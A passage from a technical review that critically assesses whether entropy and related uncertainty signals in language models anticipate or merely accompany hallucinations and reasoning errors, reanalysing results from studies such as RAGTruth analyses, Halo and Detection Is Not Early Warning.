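$$H(x_1,\dots,x_m) = H(x_1) + H(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + H(x_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1}).$$

If the model assigns equal probability to ten architects whose names begin with different tokens, the entropy of the full name is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, and all of it occurs at the first token.

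Snel and Oh also calculated the AUROC within each response, and the result for the first token varied greatly. Some of this variation is expected, because if a response has only one unsupported passage, its AUROC is the share of unmarked tokens with lower entropy than the passage's first token. That share could be 95% in one response and 50% in the next. Many errors could therefore begin at a token with ordinary entropy even though the average is close to 0.8.

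The study does not test whether entropy rises before a false passage. It groups the tokens before the first false one with those after the passage as unmarked text, and the researchers assume for simplicity that the two behave alike. If entropy started to rise a few tokens early, those tokens would count as correct text with high entropy, which would slightly lower the AUROC for the first false token. A separate part of the analysis looks at text before the first marked passage, but it numbers tokens from the beginning of the response. It compares, say, the fifth token of many responses, wherever the error comes later, so it cannot show whether entropy changes just before an error.

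### First tokens of right and wrong answers

The AUROC of 0.8 may partly reflect the difference between the start of a phrase and its middle. The unmarked tokens include many word endings and other predictable tokens, while the first false token often opens a name or a number. Short factual answers allow a fairer test, because the first token of a wrong answer can be compared with the first token of a right one.

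*On the Tip of the Tongue* makes this comparison for 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 on the English datasets. For Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first answer token and fell sharply afterwards. The first token alone separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the average over the whole answer, while the second and third tokens did much worse. This is the same pattern as in RAGTruth. A token's position within a phrase cannot explain it, because the comparison is between tokens in the same position.

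Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, obtained similar results with a score they call first-token confidence. They skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position with content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability, 0.85 if two tokens have half each, and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.820. It was 0.875 on PopQA, a collection of questions about entities, and 0.764 on TriviaQA.

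Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence with a method that needs more computation, which samples ten more answers and measures how many agree in meaning with the original. That method had a mean AUROC of 0.793, and combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Disagreement among the model's repeated answers is therefore largely visible in the distribution from which it draws the first token. The test covers only short answers from memory, and the researchers do not expect first-token confidence to catch falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability.

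Interventions support the idea that the first token determines much of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1 8B, all longer correct beginnings together fixed fewer additional errors than the first token alone. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. A fixed error doesn't prove that the model already knew the answer, because the correct first token carries information about it.

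None of this gives useful advance warning of an error. At most, the first-token entropy comes one token before the false token. This happens when a wrong answer starts with a correct token, such as the "George" shared by "George Washington" and "George Bush".

### Entropy as another model measures it

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, aligned 1,136 unsupported passages of at least three words from RAGTruth by where each began. Average entropy rose from 1.18 before the start of the passage to 1.66 at the start, where the share of words that also occur in the source fell by 0.12.

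Itkin computed the entropy for all the texts with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, because some of them were written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose full distributions are not public. The result therefore shows that the first unsupported word comes where the text is hard for a small model to predict, though the model that wrote the word may have been quite certain of it. Because the passages come from the same collection that Snel and Oh used, the two results are not independent evidence.

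Itkin also compared texts with and without hallucinations that answered the same request. The hallucinated words had 0.295 more entropy when different models had written the two texts, but only 0.090 more when the same model had written both. More than two-thirds of the first difference may thus come from the models' styles. An aligned curve compares each passage with the words just before it, by the same model, so a constant difference in style cancels out.

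As a detector of hallucinated words in general, TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.551. Itkin attributes this to the use of an outside model, but the generating model's own entropy might not do much better. An AUROC over a mixed group of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. The passages in RAGTruth have a mean length of 9.4 words, so about 11% of the hallucinated words are first words. If those had an AUROC of 0.8 and the others had 0.52, the total would be

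$$0.11 \times 0.8 + 0.89 \times 0.52 \approx 0.55.$$

A strong signal at the onset can therefore almost disappear in a test that counts every false word equally.

### A detector score that rises before the onset

Itkin also trained a detector that combines entropy with 32 other features, such as overlap with the source and a second model's judgement of whether each sentence contradicts the source. The detector is a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (BiGRU), so it processes the text in both directions, as the network of Vathul and colleagues does. Its average score was already 0.50 before the onset and rose to 0.62 by the fifteenth word of the passage.

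The score before the onset already depends on the false words, so it is not a forecast. Itkin gives this explanation for the backward-only version, whose score before the onset was 0.49. The forward-only version's score was 0.42 before the onset and rose more steeply, to 0.57.

Even the forward version uses information from later in the text. Each word receives the contradiction score of its whole sentence, so a false tenth word also affects the scores of the first nine. Another feature, the word's relative position in the response, depends on the response's final length. A fair test of forecasting would have to recompute every feature from the prefix alone.

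The size of the scores is also easy to misread. Only 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth are hallucinated, so the training procedure gives each of them about 17 times the weight of a correct word. If a word has a true probability $p$ of being hallucinated, a network that fits this weighted objective perfectly outputs

$$\frac{17p}{17p + 1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.056$, this is 0.50. A score of 0.50 before the onset therefore corresponds to the average risk of an error in the collection, not a 50% risk. The later score of 0.62 corresponds to a risk of about 9%. These conversions are approximate because the scores are averages and no network fits perfectly.

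The BiGRU detector located the starts of passages imprecisely. With a tolerance of three words, 17% of the onsets it proposed were correct, and it found 30% of the actual onsets. A simpler convolutional network, which uses only nearby words, found 52% of the actual onsets, and 15% of those it proposed were correct.

### Errors about images

In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text, questions about images and collected 763 answers with hallucinations and 465 correct ones. To align the answers, they set position 0 at the first hallucinated token in each hallucinated answer and examined the 20 tokens on either side. In the correct answers, they chose position 0 at random.

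Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 nats from the previous token to the first hallucinated one, compared with 0.012 nats at the random positions. The difference of more than twenty times that Deng and colleagues describe has little meaning. Rises and falls in entropy nearly cancel over a whole answer, so the average change at a random position is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a large ratio even if the rise at the onset is modest.

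The reported Mann–Whitney test is more informative, because its statistic divided by the number of pairs equals the AUROC. With groups of this size, the reported p-value of 0.0004 implies an AUROC of about 0.56 for the jump in entropy. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the jump is weak evidence about any single answer. Random positions also include many tokens in the middle of words, where entropy rarely rises, so a comparison with the starts of correct phrases might show an even smaller difference.

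Unlike Snel and Oh's analysis of RAGTruth, this one compares the two groups at each position before the onset. The differences there were much smaller than at the onset, which suggests that the change in entropy mostly coincides with the error. In one of the paper's examples, however, the model describes a tidy living room as a mess, and entropy spikes sharply several times in the words before the false description. These spikes could be a warning, or they could reflect ordinary choices of wording like those in correct answers.

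In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, correct answers had higher average entropy than wrong ones throughout, the reverse of the usual result in mathematics. The longest unbroken stretch of low entropy averaged 21.4 tokens in hallucinated answers and 17.6 in correct ones. An error about an image can thus begin with a jump in entropy even when the rest of the answer is more confident than a correct one. A detector that flags entropy above a fixed threshold might miss a jump that starts from such a low level.

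### The first invalid step of a solution

Studies of mathematical reasoning usually align uncertainty with errors at the level of a step. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write long chains of reasoning, wrote to competition problems. They split each solution into segments at blank lines. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each segment was valid, and humans checked its judgements. They defined a failure onset as an invalid segment directly after a valid one.

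More than 85% of the onsets were in the first 30% of the solution, but in a 9,000-token solution, an onset in that range can come as late as token 2,700. An onset's relative position also depends on how much the model writes after the error. If a solution goes wrong at segment 12 and ends at segment 40, the onset is at 30% of its length. If the model continues to segment 120, the same onset is at 10%. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong solutions have many more segments than correct ones and that most of the extra length follows the onset, so the long continuation makes the errors look earlier.

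Average entropy rose sharply in the onset segment compared with the segments around it, but a segment's average doesn't show when the rise occurred within it. Suppose a segment has 40 tokens and the first false one is token 25. A spike of 4 extra nats at token 5 would precede the error by 20 tokens, one at token 25 would coincide with it, and one at token 35 would follow it by 10 tokens. Each would raise the segment's average by the same 0.1 nats. The paper describes high entropy as a sign of "imminent failure" and uses it to decide when to try other continuations, but the aligned averages are equally consistent with entropy rising only after the first false token.

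The researchers also restarted failed solutions from the end of the last valid segment. In more than 20% of them, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. In these cases the error was not yet inevitable, so a warning at the start of the next segment would have been useful.

That percentage depends on the number of continuations. If each has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 19% of the time with 4 continuations and 56% of the time with 16. Starting again from the question might also rescue some failed solutions, so a comparison with the same number of fresh attempts would show how much the last valid segment matters.

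In the other failures, nearly 80%, none of the new continuations was correct, even though they started before the first invalid segment. Either the chance of success was too small to show up in the sample, or the solution had already taken a wrong direction without stating anything false, or the model could not solve the problem at all. In such cases, a spike in uncertainty at the first invalid step accompanies a visible error but comes too late to warn of the failure.

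### Whether uncertainty stays high

Zhu and colleagues report that entropy remains higher in the invalid segments after the onset, whereas Snel and Oh found almost no signal after the first false token. The two results cover different stretches of text. The marked passages in RAGTruth are mostly short, often a single name or claim, and the tokens after the first mostly complete it. Later segments of a solution contain new decisions about what to calculate, so entropy can rise again.

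The labels also differ. Annotators of RAGTruth marked every token of an unsupported passage, whereas a segment of a solution counts as invalid if it introduces an error. A step that follows logically from an earlier mistake can count as valid. This must happen often, because wrong solutions tend to continue long after the first error, yet 43.5% of them have exactly one invalid segment. Later invalid segments may therefore contain new mistakes, each with its own rise in entropy, rather than consequences of the first.

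The evidence for a lasting rise is also weak. The paper compares the entropy of all invalid segments with that of all valid ones. Onset segments, where the spike occurs, make up a large part of the invalid group, so the spike may account for some of the difference. Position may also account for some of it, since onsets are concentrated near the beginning of a solution and entropy can fall as the solution progresses. The paper's introduction describes uncertainty away from the onsets as stable, which fits a brief spike better than a lasting rise.

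A model can still be hallucinating after its entropy returns to a low level. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that a word has a 90.2% chance of being hallucinated if the previous word was, and a 0.6% chance if it was not, so the risk is still very high shortly after an onset. A detector that retains evidence from the onset can do better than one that judges each word separately. The BiGRU had an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a logistic regression on the same features. When Itkin trained and tested the network on words in random order, its AUROC fell to 0.791.

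The averages over contradictory passages in *Lost in Stories* are equally consistent with a brief spike in uncertainty and a lasting rise. In a 20-token passage, the 12% increase found for the larger of the two models could come from one token with 3.9 bits of uncertainty and nineteen ordinary ones, or from a small increase at every token.

*Lost in Stories* nevertheless calls entropy an "early-warning signal" and recommends that a system check the story whenever local entropy exceeds a threshold. But it measures the entropy of errors only within the erroneous text. If a story says that a character has green eyes and later that they are brown, the contradiction starts with the later description. For entropy to give an early warning, it would have to be higher in the sentences before that description than in comparable sentences before a correct one. The study does show that the check would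 often run in the right part of the story. It could usefully prompt the model to revise a contradiction it had begun to write, but it would be detecting the error rather than forecasting it.

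## Whether uncertainty rises before the first visible error

Uncertainty might jump a few tokens before an error or climb slowly over hundreds of tokens. It might also peak at a fork between possible continuations, long before the visible error that follows from it.

### A rise a few tokens ahead

The most specific claim that uncertainty rises shortly before failure comes from *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Halo, monitors a language model during long reasoning tasks and restarts it from a summary when too much uncertainty has accumulated. The paper reports that attention entropy typically rises sharply 2 to 4 tokens before the reasoning collapses. The mean lead was 3.2 tokens with averaging over all layers of the network and 0.8 tokens with the final layer alone.

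As explained earlier, attention entropy measures how widely the model attends to its prefix, not how uncertain it is about the next token. At each layer, components called attention heads assign a weight to every token in the prefix, and the weights add up to 1. If $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$, the attention entropy of one head is

$$-\sum_i a_i \log a_i.$$

Even a well-established lead for this quantity wouldn't show that next-token entropy anticipates errors.

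The maximum possible attention entropy also grows with the length of the text, from $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, over a prefix of 100 tokens to 6.9 nats over 1,000. Attention entropy could therefore rise during a correct solution too. Li and colleagues do not compare failed solutions with correct ones of the same length, so the rise may not be specific to failures.

The timing is also unclear, because the paper measures the lead in tokens but describes labelling collapse only by step. On 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, annotators marked the first step whose logic deviated from the correct solution. Reference solutions in Omni-MATH average about 850 tokens, and the paper gives the average length of the reasoning as about 28 steps, so a step has roughly 30 tokens and the lead is about a tenth of a step. The rise occurs in the last few words of the previous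 step if the collapse is counted from the start of the faulty step, but it may occur inside the faulty step if the collapse is counted from the first false token. Elsewhere the paper equates collapse with a drop in accuracy, which is measured across many solutions and so has no position within a single one.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the leads and don't define a sharp increase. Without a definition, chance could produce a similar lead. If a researcher looks for the largest rise among the five tokens before each collapse, and those rises fall at random, the average lead is $(1+2+3+4+5)/5$, or 3 tokens. Running the same search before arbitrary tokens in correct solutions would reveal the problem.

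The paper's other evidence does not show whether uncertainty rises before the error either. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between Halo's accumulated uncertainty score and "semantic drift", the distance between the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) and those of GPT-4o on the same problem. OpenAI does not expose GPT-4o's hidden states, and the paper does not explain how the researchers obtained them. Comparing vectors from two different networks also requires first mapping one set onto the other. Even if the measure were sound, two quantities that both grow over the course of a solution will correlate strongly regardless of which rises first.

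They also state that once the score passes its threshold, the probability of a logical error exceeds 85%. In one of their tables, Llama-3-70B without Halo solves 12.5% of the Omni-MATH problems, so 87.5% of its solutions fail with or without an alarm. (Another table gives 76.8% for Llama-3.1-70B on the same benchmark. Two further tables report success rates of 56.8% and 49.7% for Halo with the same model and settings.)

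The paper's worked example contradicts its claim that uncertainty rises before the first error. The model has to find the smallest positive integer $x$ for which $\log_2(x^2-4x) > 5$. At step 15, attention entropy jumps from a baseline of 0.8 to 3.2, and the model begins to consider complex numbers. But at step 14 the model has already given the roots of $x^2-4x-32$ as about 8.4 and −4.4, when they are exactly 8 and −4. Under the paper's labelling rule, the error therefore occurs by step 14, before the spike.

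The numbers in the example are also inconsistent. At each step Halo adds $0.85\bar H - 2.5$ to its score, where $\bar H$ is the mean attention entropy, and it intervenes when the total reaches 5. An entropy of 3.2 adds only 0.22, and each earlier step at the baseline subtracts 1.82, so the score could not have reached the stated 5.2 at step 15.

In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues compared the steps at which Halo intervened with the steps at which the unassisted model failed, and found that the two distributions aligned closely in seven domains. The distributions would also align if Halo intervened too late in half of the solutions and early in the rest.

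### Alarms compared with chance

A monitor that raises an alarm at a random 1% of tokens has a 63% chance of raising at least one in any stretch of 100 tokens. Many errors will therefore come after an alarm by chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a protocol that compares monitors with random alarms. The protocol sets each monitor's threshold on validation data and gives separate scores for classifying finished responses, detecting failures under way and warning before failures begin.

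They applied the protocol to repetitive degeneration, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, in three open models. In two of the models, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) raised an alarm before the repetition began in most degenerate responses. None of the six untrained baselines gave early warning much more often than random alarms did. Raw entropy is also an untrained score, so a claim that it gives early warning needs to be tested against random alarms too.

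Even the trained probes may identify a response that will fail without indicating when the failure will start. Adding small trainable components to the network below the probe more than doubled the share of tokens the probe flagged just before the onset of failure, largely because the probe flagged degenerate responses long before the onset.

Other claims of early warning don't measure how far the warning precedes the error. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) presents a risk score, learned from internal activations, that crosses its threshold within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the first factual error. The direction isn't given, so the crossing could come just after the error. In the paper's example, "The capital of France is Zurich", the score spikes near "Zurich". Stopping generation at the crossing saved an average of 18.4 tokens on hallucinated answers, which is useful but only requires detecting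 errors soon after they occur.

*FoE* (2026) models new errors as more likely when entropy in a local window has both a high average and a high variance. The model relates the window at step $t$ to an error created at the same step, so a good fit would support the view that uncertainty accompanies errors. A test of whether uncertainty anticipates errors would need a window that ends before the error begins.

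In one wrong solution from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the first observable error aligns with only one of several uncertainty peaks, at token 500. In both this solution and a correct one from the same paper, the largest peaks relative to the surrounding text occur at structural boundaries, such as the opening and the "Final Answer" heading. A researcher who searched backwards from an error would therefore probably find a peak, even though most peaks in these solutions do not mark an error.

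### Slow drift over a long output

Language models can also become more uncertain gradually as they generate text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared two averages at each position $t$. One is the model's entropy when it continues its own text, and the other is its log loss on human text, which is the mean surprisal of the tokens that people actually wrote:

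$$\bar H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}\bigl[-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr], \qquad \bar L_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\bigl[-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr].$$

A model is entropy-calibrated if, averaged over whole texts, its uncertainty while writing equals its uncertainty on real text.

The researchers gave models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs and had them generate up to 1,024 more. They averaged 5,000 outputs for each combination of model and dataset. Entropy per token rose along the model's own text, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, so a late position in a document is not enough to explain the rise. The difference is that during generation the model's context contains its own earlier output, including any mistakes in it.

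On ordinary text, the gap between entropy and loss was only slightly smaller in larger models. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it shrank roughly as model size to the power of −0.13 on Wikipedia passages and stories, and −0.35 on code. A model ten times larger would have a gap about 26% smaller on text and 55% smaller on code. For the older Llama 2 and Pythia models, size made almost no difference on text.

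Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, lowered entropy but raised the loss on human text. In the largest models, tuning lowered entropy below the loss. Sampling at a lower temperature also lowered entropy and raised loss. An entropy level that is unusual for an instruction-tuned model may therefore be normal for its base model. These comparisons average over whole outputs, so they do not show whether entropy still drifts upwards after instruction tuning.

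Average entropy can rise smoothly even if it does not rise smoothly in any single output. Cao and colleagues illustrate error accumulation with a simplified model in which some tokens occurred only once in training. Generating one of these rare tokens "derails" the model, and all later tokens come from a high-entropy distribution. Suppose this happens with a probability of 0.1% at each token and raises entropy from 2 nats to 5. After 500 tokens, 39% of outputs have derailed and the average entropy is 3.2 nats. After 1,000 tokens, 63% have derailed and the average is 3.9. The average climbs steadily, although each output's entropy jumps at most once. That jump comes after the bad token, so rising entropy does not anticipate the error in this model.

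Even if entropy drifts gradually within single outputs, the drift is a poor way to locate an error. Suppose entropy rises by 0.5 nats over 1,000 tokens and varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Between two neighbouring windows of $w$ tokens, the drift raises the mean by $0.0005w$, while the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/w}$ if the tokens vary independently. The two are equal at $w = 200$, and in any shorter window the noise exceeds the drift. Drift could therefore at best show that a long output had entered a stretch where errors were more likely. Cao and colleagues did not label errors in the outputs, so their curves can't show whether errors become more likely as entropy drifts.

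In mathematical reasoning, entropy more often falls as the solution proceeds. *InfoDensity* (2026) found that it fell more steeply in correct solutions than in wrong ones. In wrong solutions by two Qwen base models on two harder datasets, entropy instead started low and then stayed flat or rose slightly. The paper suggests that uncertainty accumulates as flawed reasoning continues, which would make the rise a consequence of the flaw. The researchers stretched the solutions to a common length before averaging their entropy curves, and did not mark where the errors began.

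Many errors also come too early for a slow drift to precede them. In 270 answers to questions about images, Deng and colleagues found that wrong claims were concentrated in the first 20% of the output. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, although long continuations after an error exaggerate the concentration.

### Instability over a conversation

*Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, an unreviewed preprint by Pendyala, claims that instability appears whole turns before a failure in a conversation. Its instability score is based on whether each response passes or fails each of five criteria, such as factual grounding and awareness of risk, rather than on token probabilities. The score combines the recent increase in failed criteria, the longest run of responses with a failure, and the largest recent change on a single criterion.

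The data contain 1,994 responses from 237 conversations. Pendyala tried eleven combinations of a short and a long window for the score. In the combination with the largest effect, a failure within the next five turns was 1.58 times as likely after a score in the top quarter as after one in the bottom quarter. That result comes from 542 responses in only 22 conversations. The score did not predict hallucinations with any combination.

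Because the score is built from earlier failures, it may only identify difficult conversations, in which failures are frequent throughout. The significance test makes this problem worse by treating responses from the same conversation as independent. Pendyala also cites the correlation of 0.795 between neighbouring scores, for windows of 7 and 20 turns, as evidence that instability is a lasting phase. But neighbouring seven-turn windows share six turns, so their averages would have a correlation of $6/7$, or 0.86, even if the individual values were unrelated. The permutation test shuffles the finished scores, which removes both the overlap and any real persistence, so it cannot separate their effects.

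### Forks before the visible error

Entropy could also peak before a visible error, at an earlier fork that leads to it. In the tank example, the word "total" led to a false statement 15 tokens later. This would require entropy to be higher at such a fork than at harmless choices.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in answers that GPT-3.5 had generated by greedy decoding. At each position, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from each. They then measured how far the distribution of final answers at each position had moved from the starting distribution, and fitted a change-point model, which divides the curve into straight segments and estimates where it breaks abruptly. The procedure used about a million tokens per answer, so they limited it to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one change point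 ranged from none for simple questions about coin flips to 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 27% for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and 43% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

The tokens that affected the answer included punctuation as well as names and numbers. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". One choice led to $3,528 and the other to $504. Both are wrong, so the choice changed the answer but did not determine whether it was correct.

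In other examples, the fork and the visible error are the same token. The answer that switched from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara did so where the model first named the wrong actress. In a physics question, the distribution collapsed when the model wrote the acceleration as 9.8 instead of 8.9. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, which implies an entropy of at least 1 nat, but entropy was high only at the wrong number.

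Uncertainty over the final answer behaved differently in the Tunney example. The leading answer started with a probability of only about 40%, and the distribution stayed stable for more than 30 tokens. At token 34, nearly all the probability moved to the wrong name. An alarm based on answer entropy would have been on from the first token and switched off as the error occurred. It would have shown that the answer was unsettled, but not that token 34 was about to decide it.

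### Whether entropy finds the forks

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether forks are just improbable tokens. They found only a very slight positive correlation between the probability of a change point and the probability of the generated token. Many of the most certain change points were at tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

This is surprising, because a likely token cannot change the outcome much. As in the tank example, the token's probability $p$ limits the fall $\Delta$ in the chance of a correct answer, which can be at most $1-p$. Under greedy decoding, entropy is never below the chosen token's surprisal, so

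$$H_t \ge -\log p \ge -\log(1-\Delta).$$

A fall of 0.5 at a single token therefore requires an entropy of at least 0.69 nats, although this minimum does not apply with random sampling.

The measured correlation may have several explanations. The change-point model estimates how certain a break is, not how large it is, and Bigelow and colleagues had to adjust it because it tended to find false breaks in nearly flat curves. Some changes also extend over several tokens. There may also be an offset of one position, because $o_t$ still averages over the candidates at position $t$. The effect of choosing "Mia" doesn't appear until the distribution at the next position, where "Sara" is almost certain. Finally, the researchers correlated change points with the probability of the chosen token, not with entropy. The result therefore doesn't rule out high entropy at large forks.

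High entropy without a fork is easier to demonstrate. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls every token with entropy above 0.672 a "forking token", a threshold set at the 80th percentile in a sample of a million tokens. By this definition, a typical 500-token solution has about 100 forks. To support the name, the researchers set separate temperatures for these tokens and for the rest on two mathematics competitions, and concluded that the high-entropy tokens benefit from more randomness. This shows that the tokens matter as a group, but not that each one changes the answer, and the resampled answers from GPT-3.5 often had no change point.

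Many of the remaining high-entropy positions are harmless choices of wording. For example, a model can split its probability between "company" and "company's" without affecting the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), which gives this example, therefore uses entropy only to select candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens and generates continuations to test whether the result changes. This removes false forks, but it cannot recover a fork whose entropy was too low for it to be selected.

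*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) removed tokens and measured the effect on performance to find those that a model needs to reason correctly. On MATH500, the size of the effect was nearly unrelated to entropy, with a correlation below 0.07 in absolute value, or less than 0.5% of the variance. However, the study averaged the effect over all occurrences of a vocabulary item, so it could miss forks, which are single positions in particular outputs. A word such as "so" could be decisive in one sentence and irrelevant in the next, and the average would hide this difference.

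Resampling can also fail to show when a model made a decision. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which resamples whole sentences of reasoning, found that some replacements keep the original meaning because the preceding text already determines what comes next, so it also measures a sentence's importance using only replacements with a different meaning. If nearly every replacement for a false sentence is equally false, the model settled on the error earlier. Entropy could then be low at the start of that sentence even if it was high at the earlier choice, but a researcher would have to find that choice and measure its entropy to know.

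## Predicting a wrong answer from the prompt or the opening of the output

Studying whether uncertainty predicts a wrong final answer is much easier than locating a fork, which can take hundreds of rollouts at a single position. An answer key supplies the labels, so nobody has to mark where the error starts. Researchers have tried to predict wrong answers from the first few hundred tokens of an output, and even from the prompt alone.

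### Before the first token of output

A language model can compute a probability for each token of a prompt, as it does for its own output, so the words of a question have surprisals and entropies too.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predicted a model's errors on questions about figurative language from four measures taken at each token of the input sentence: surprisal, entropy, a variant of surprisal that penalizes a widely spread distribution, and how much the token changes the log-probability of the next one. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the mean and maximum of each measure to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. A second version adds features of the figurative phrase itself, such as the number of surprisal peaks inside it. When the question was whether "caught between a rock and a hard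 place" was literal or figurative in a given sentence, the estimated risk of an error was 81%, and the model did answer wrongly.

The experiments covered seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (for example, "Washington" for the US government). The scores are F1 values, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags). For Llama-3.1-8B on idioms, the neural network had an F1 of 0 when it used only the mean log-probability of the input, 0.41 with the sentence features and 0.50 with the phrase features as well.

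F1 is hard to interpret here because it depends on how often the model is wrong. A rule that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate $q$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

Flagging every answer as wrong gives an F1 of 0.98 when the error rate is 97%, without using any information about the question. For the smallest Qwen model on one metonymy dataset, three simple baselines each score 0.983, which is what flagging everything would produce. For Llama-3.2-3B on the other metonymy dataset, all three baselines score 0.722, while the new features score between 0.61 and 0.72. An F1 of 0 means the classifier caught no errors at its threshold, so flagging everything would have done better. The new features help a classifier find some errors that the baselines miss, but AUROC would measure more directly how well they rank questions by risk.

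Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, do report AUROCs. For each attention head and each token of the question, they compute

$$-\log \sum_i a_i^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. This is a relative of the attention entropy in Li and colleagues' Halo that gives large weights more influence. They average it over the question, which leaves one number per head, and train a logistic regression on these numbers to predict whether the answer will be correct. The training data were 50,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, whose questions come with long supporting passages, and MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

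Using the question tokens alone, the method had an average AUROC of 0.74 over five models, compared with 0.63 for a logistic regression on the models' hidden states. The main version, which scores completed answers, reached 0.88. Some of the signal in the question may come from its length, since the maximum possible attention entropy grows with the number of tokens.

Ostmeier and colleagues also suggest that the signal gets stronger in larger models, with an average of 0.81 for Qwen3-32B and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. But these averages cover different datasets. Qwen3-32B has no result for HotpotQA, which had by far the lowest average of the three datasets, at 0.60 compared with 0.79 for each of the others.

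A score computed from the prompt is the same for every answer to that prompt. If a model answers one question 20 times and gets it right 12 times, the score cannot separate the 12 right answers from the 8 wrong ones, so its AUROC within the question is exactly 0.5. Over many questions it can still be high. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of error on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A score that only identifies the harder half has an AUROC of

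$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80.$$

A predictor can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.74 using only how hard the question is for that model. Better forecasts are possible in principle, because Ostmeier and colleagues used nearly greedy decoding, which means the prompt almost determines the answer. A predictor like this could help a system send hard questions to a stronger model before generating anything, but it can't indicate where in the answer the model will go wrong.

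### The first few hundred tokens

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured how a forecast changes as more of the output becomes available. They generated one solution per question, at a temperature of 0.6, and recorded the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens at each position, or the top 20 for two models available only through an API. From these they computed five measures:

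- the entropy
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- minus the logarithm of the highest probability
- the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability
- the share of the recorded tokens whose probability is at least 90% of the highest one

Thoria and colleagues computed the mean and maximum of each measure over the first $T$ tokens, giving ten features for each window. They used $T$ = 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, as well as the full solution. To limit the effect of length, they removed everything after the final answer. For each window, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was wrong and tested it on held-out questions.

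They compared the windows by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging an answer varies. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area about equal to the failure rate. Gemma4-31B failed on 43 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a random ranking would have an area of about 0.22. The area was 0.38 with the first 128 tokens, 0.45 with the first 512, and 0.40 with the full solution.

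In the pattern Thoria and colleagues call committed failure, the area rises to a peak at an early window and then falls. They interpret the peak as the commitment point, where the model locks onto a wrong line of reasoning. In the other pattern, persistent uncertainty, the full solution gives the best forecast. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the area rose from about 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full solution, so most of what the features could predict was available early even in this case.

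They examined 23 configurations, mostly pairs of a model and a dataset, with one pair split by difficulty. Fourteen showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The paper reports that its predictions held in 20 of the 23, a result that would be very unlikely by chance. The predictions concern the difference

$$\Delta = \text{area for the best early window} - \text{area for the full solution},$$

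which should be positive in committed failure and negative in persistent uncertainty.

This result is much weaker than it appears. Thoria and colleagues classify a configuration as committed only if $\Delta$ is positive, so all 14 committed cases agree with the prediction by definition. Of the nine persistent cases, six had a negative $\Delta$, as predicted, and three were slightly above zero. Fair coin flips would match the prediction at least as often 25% of the time. Choosing the best of several early windows also raises $\Delta$, since one of them will often exceed the full solution by chance alone.

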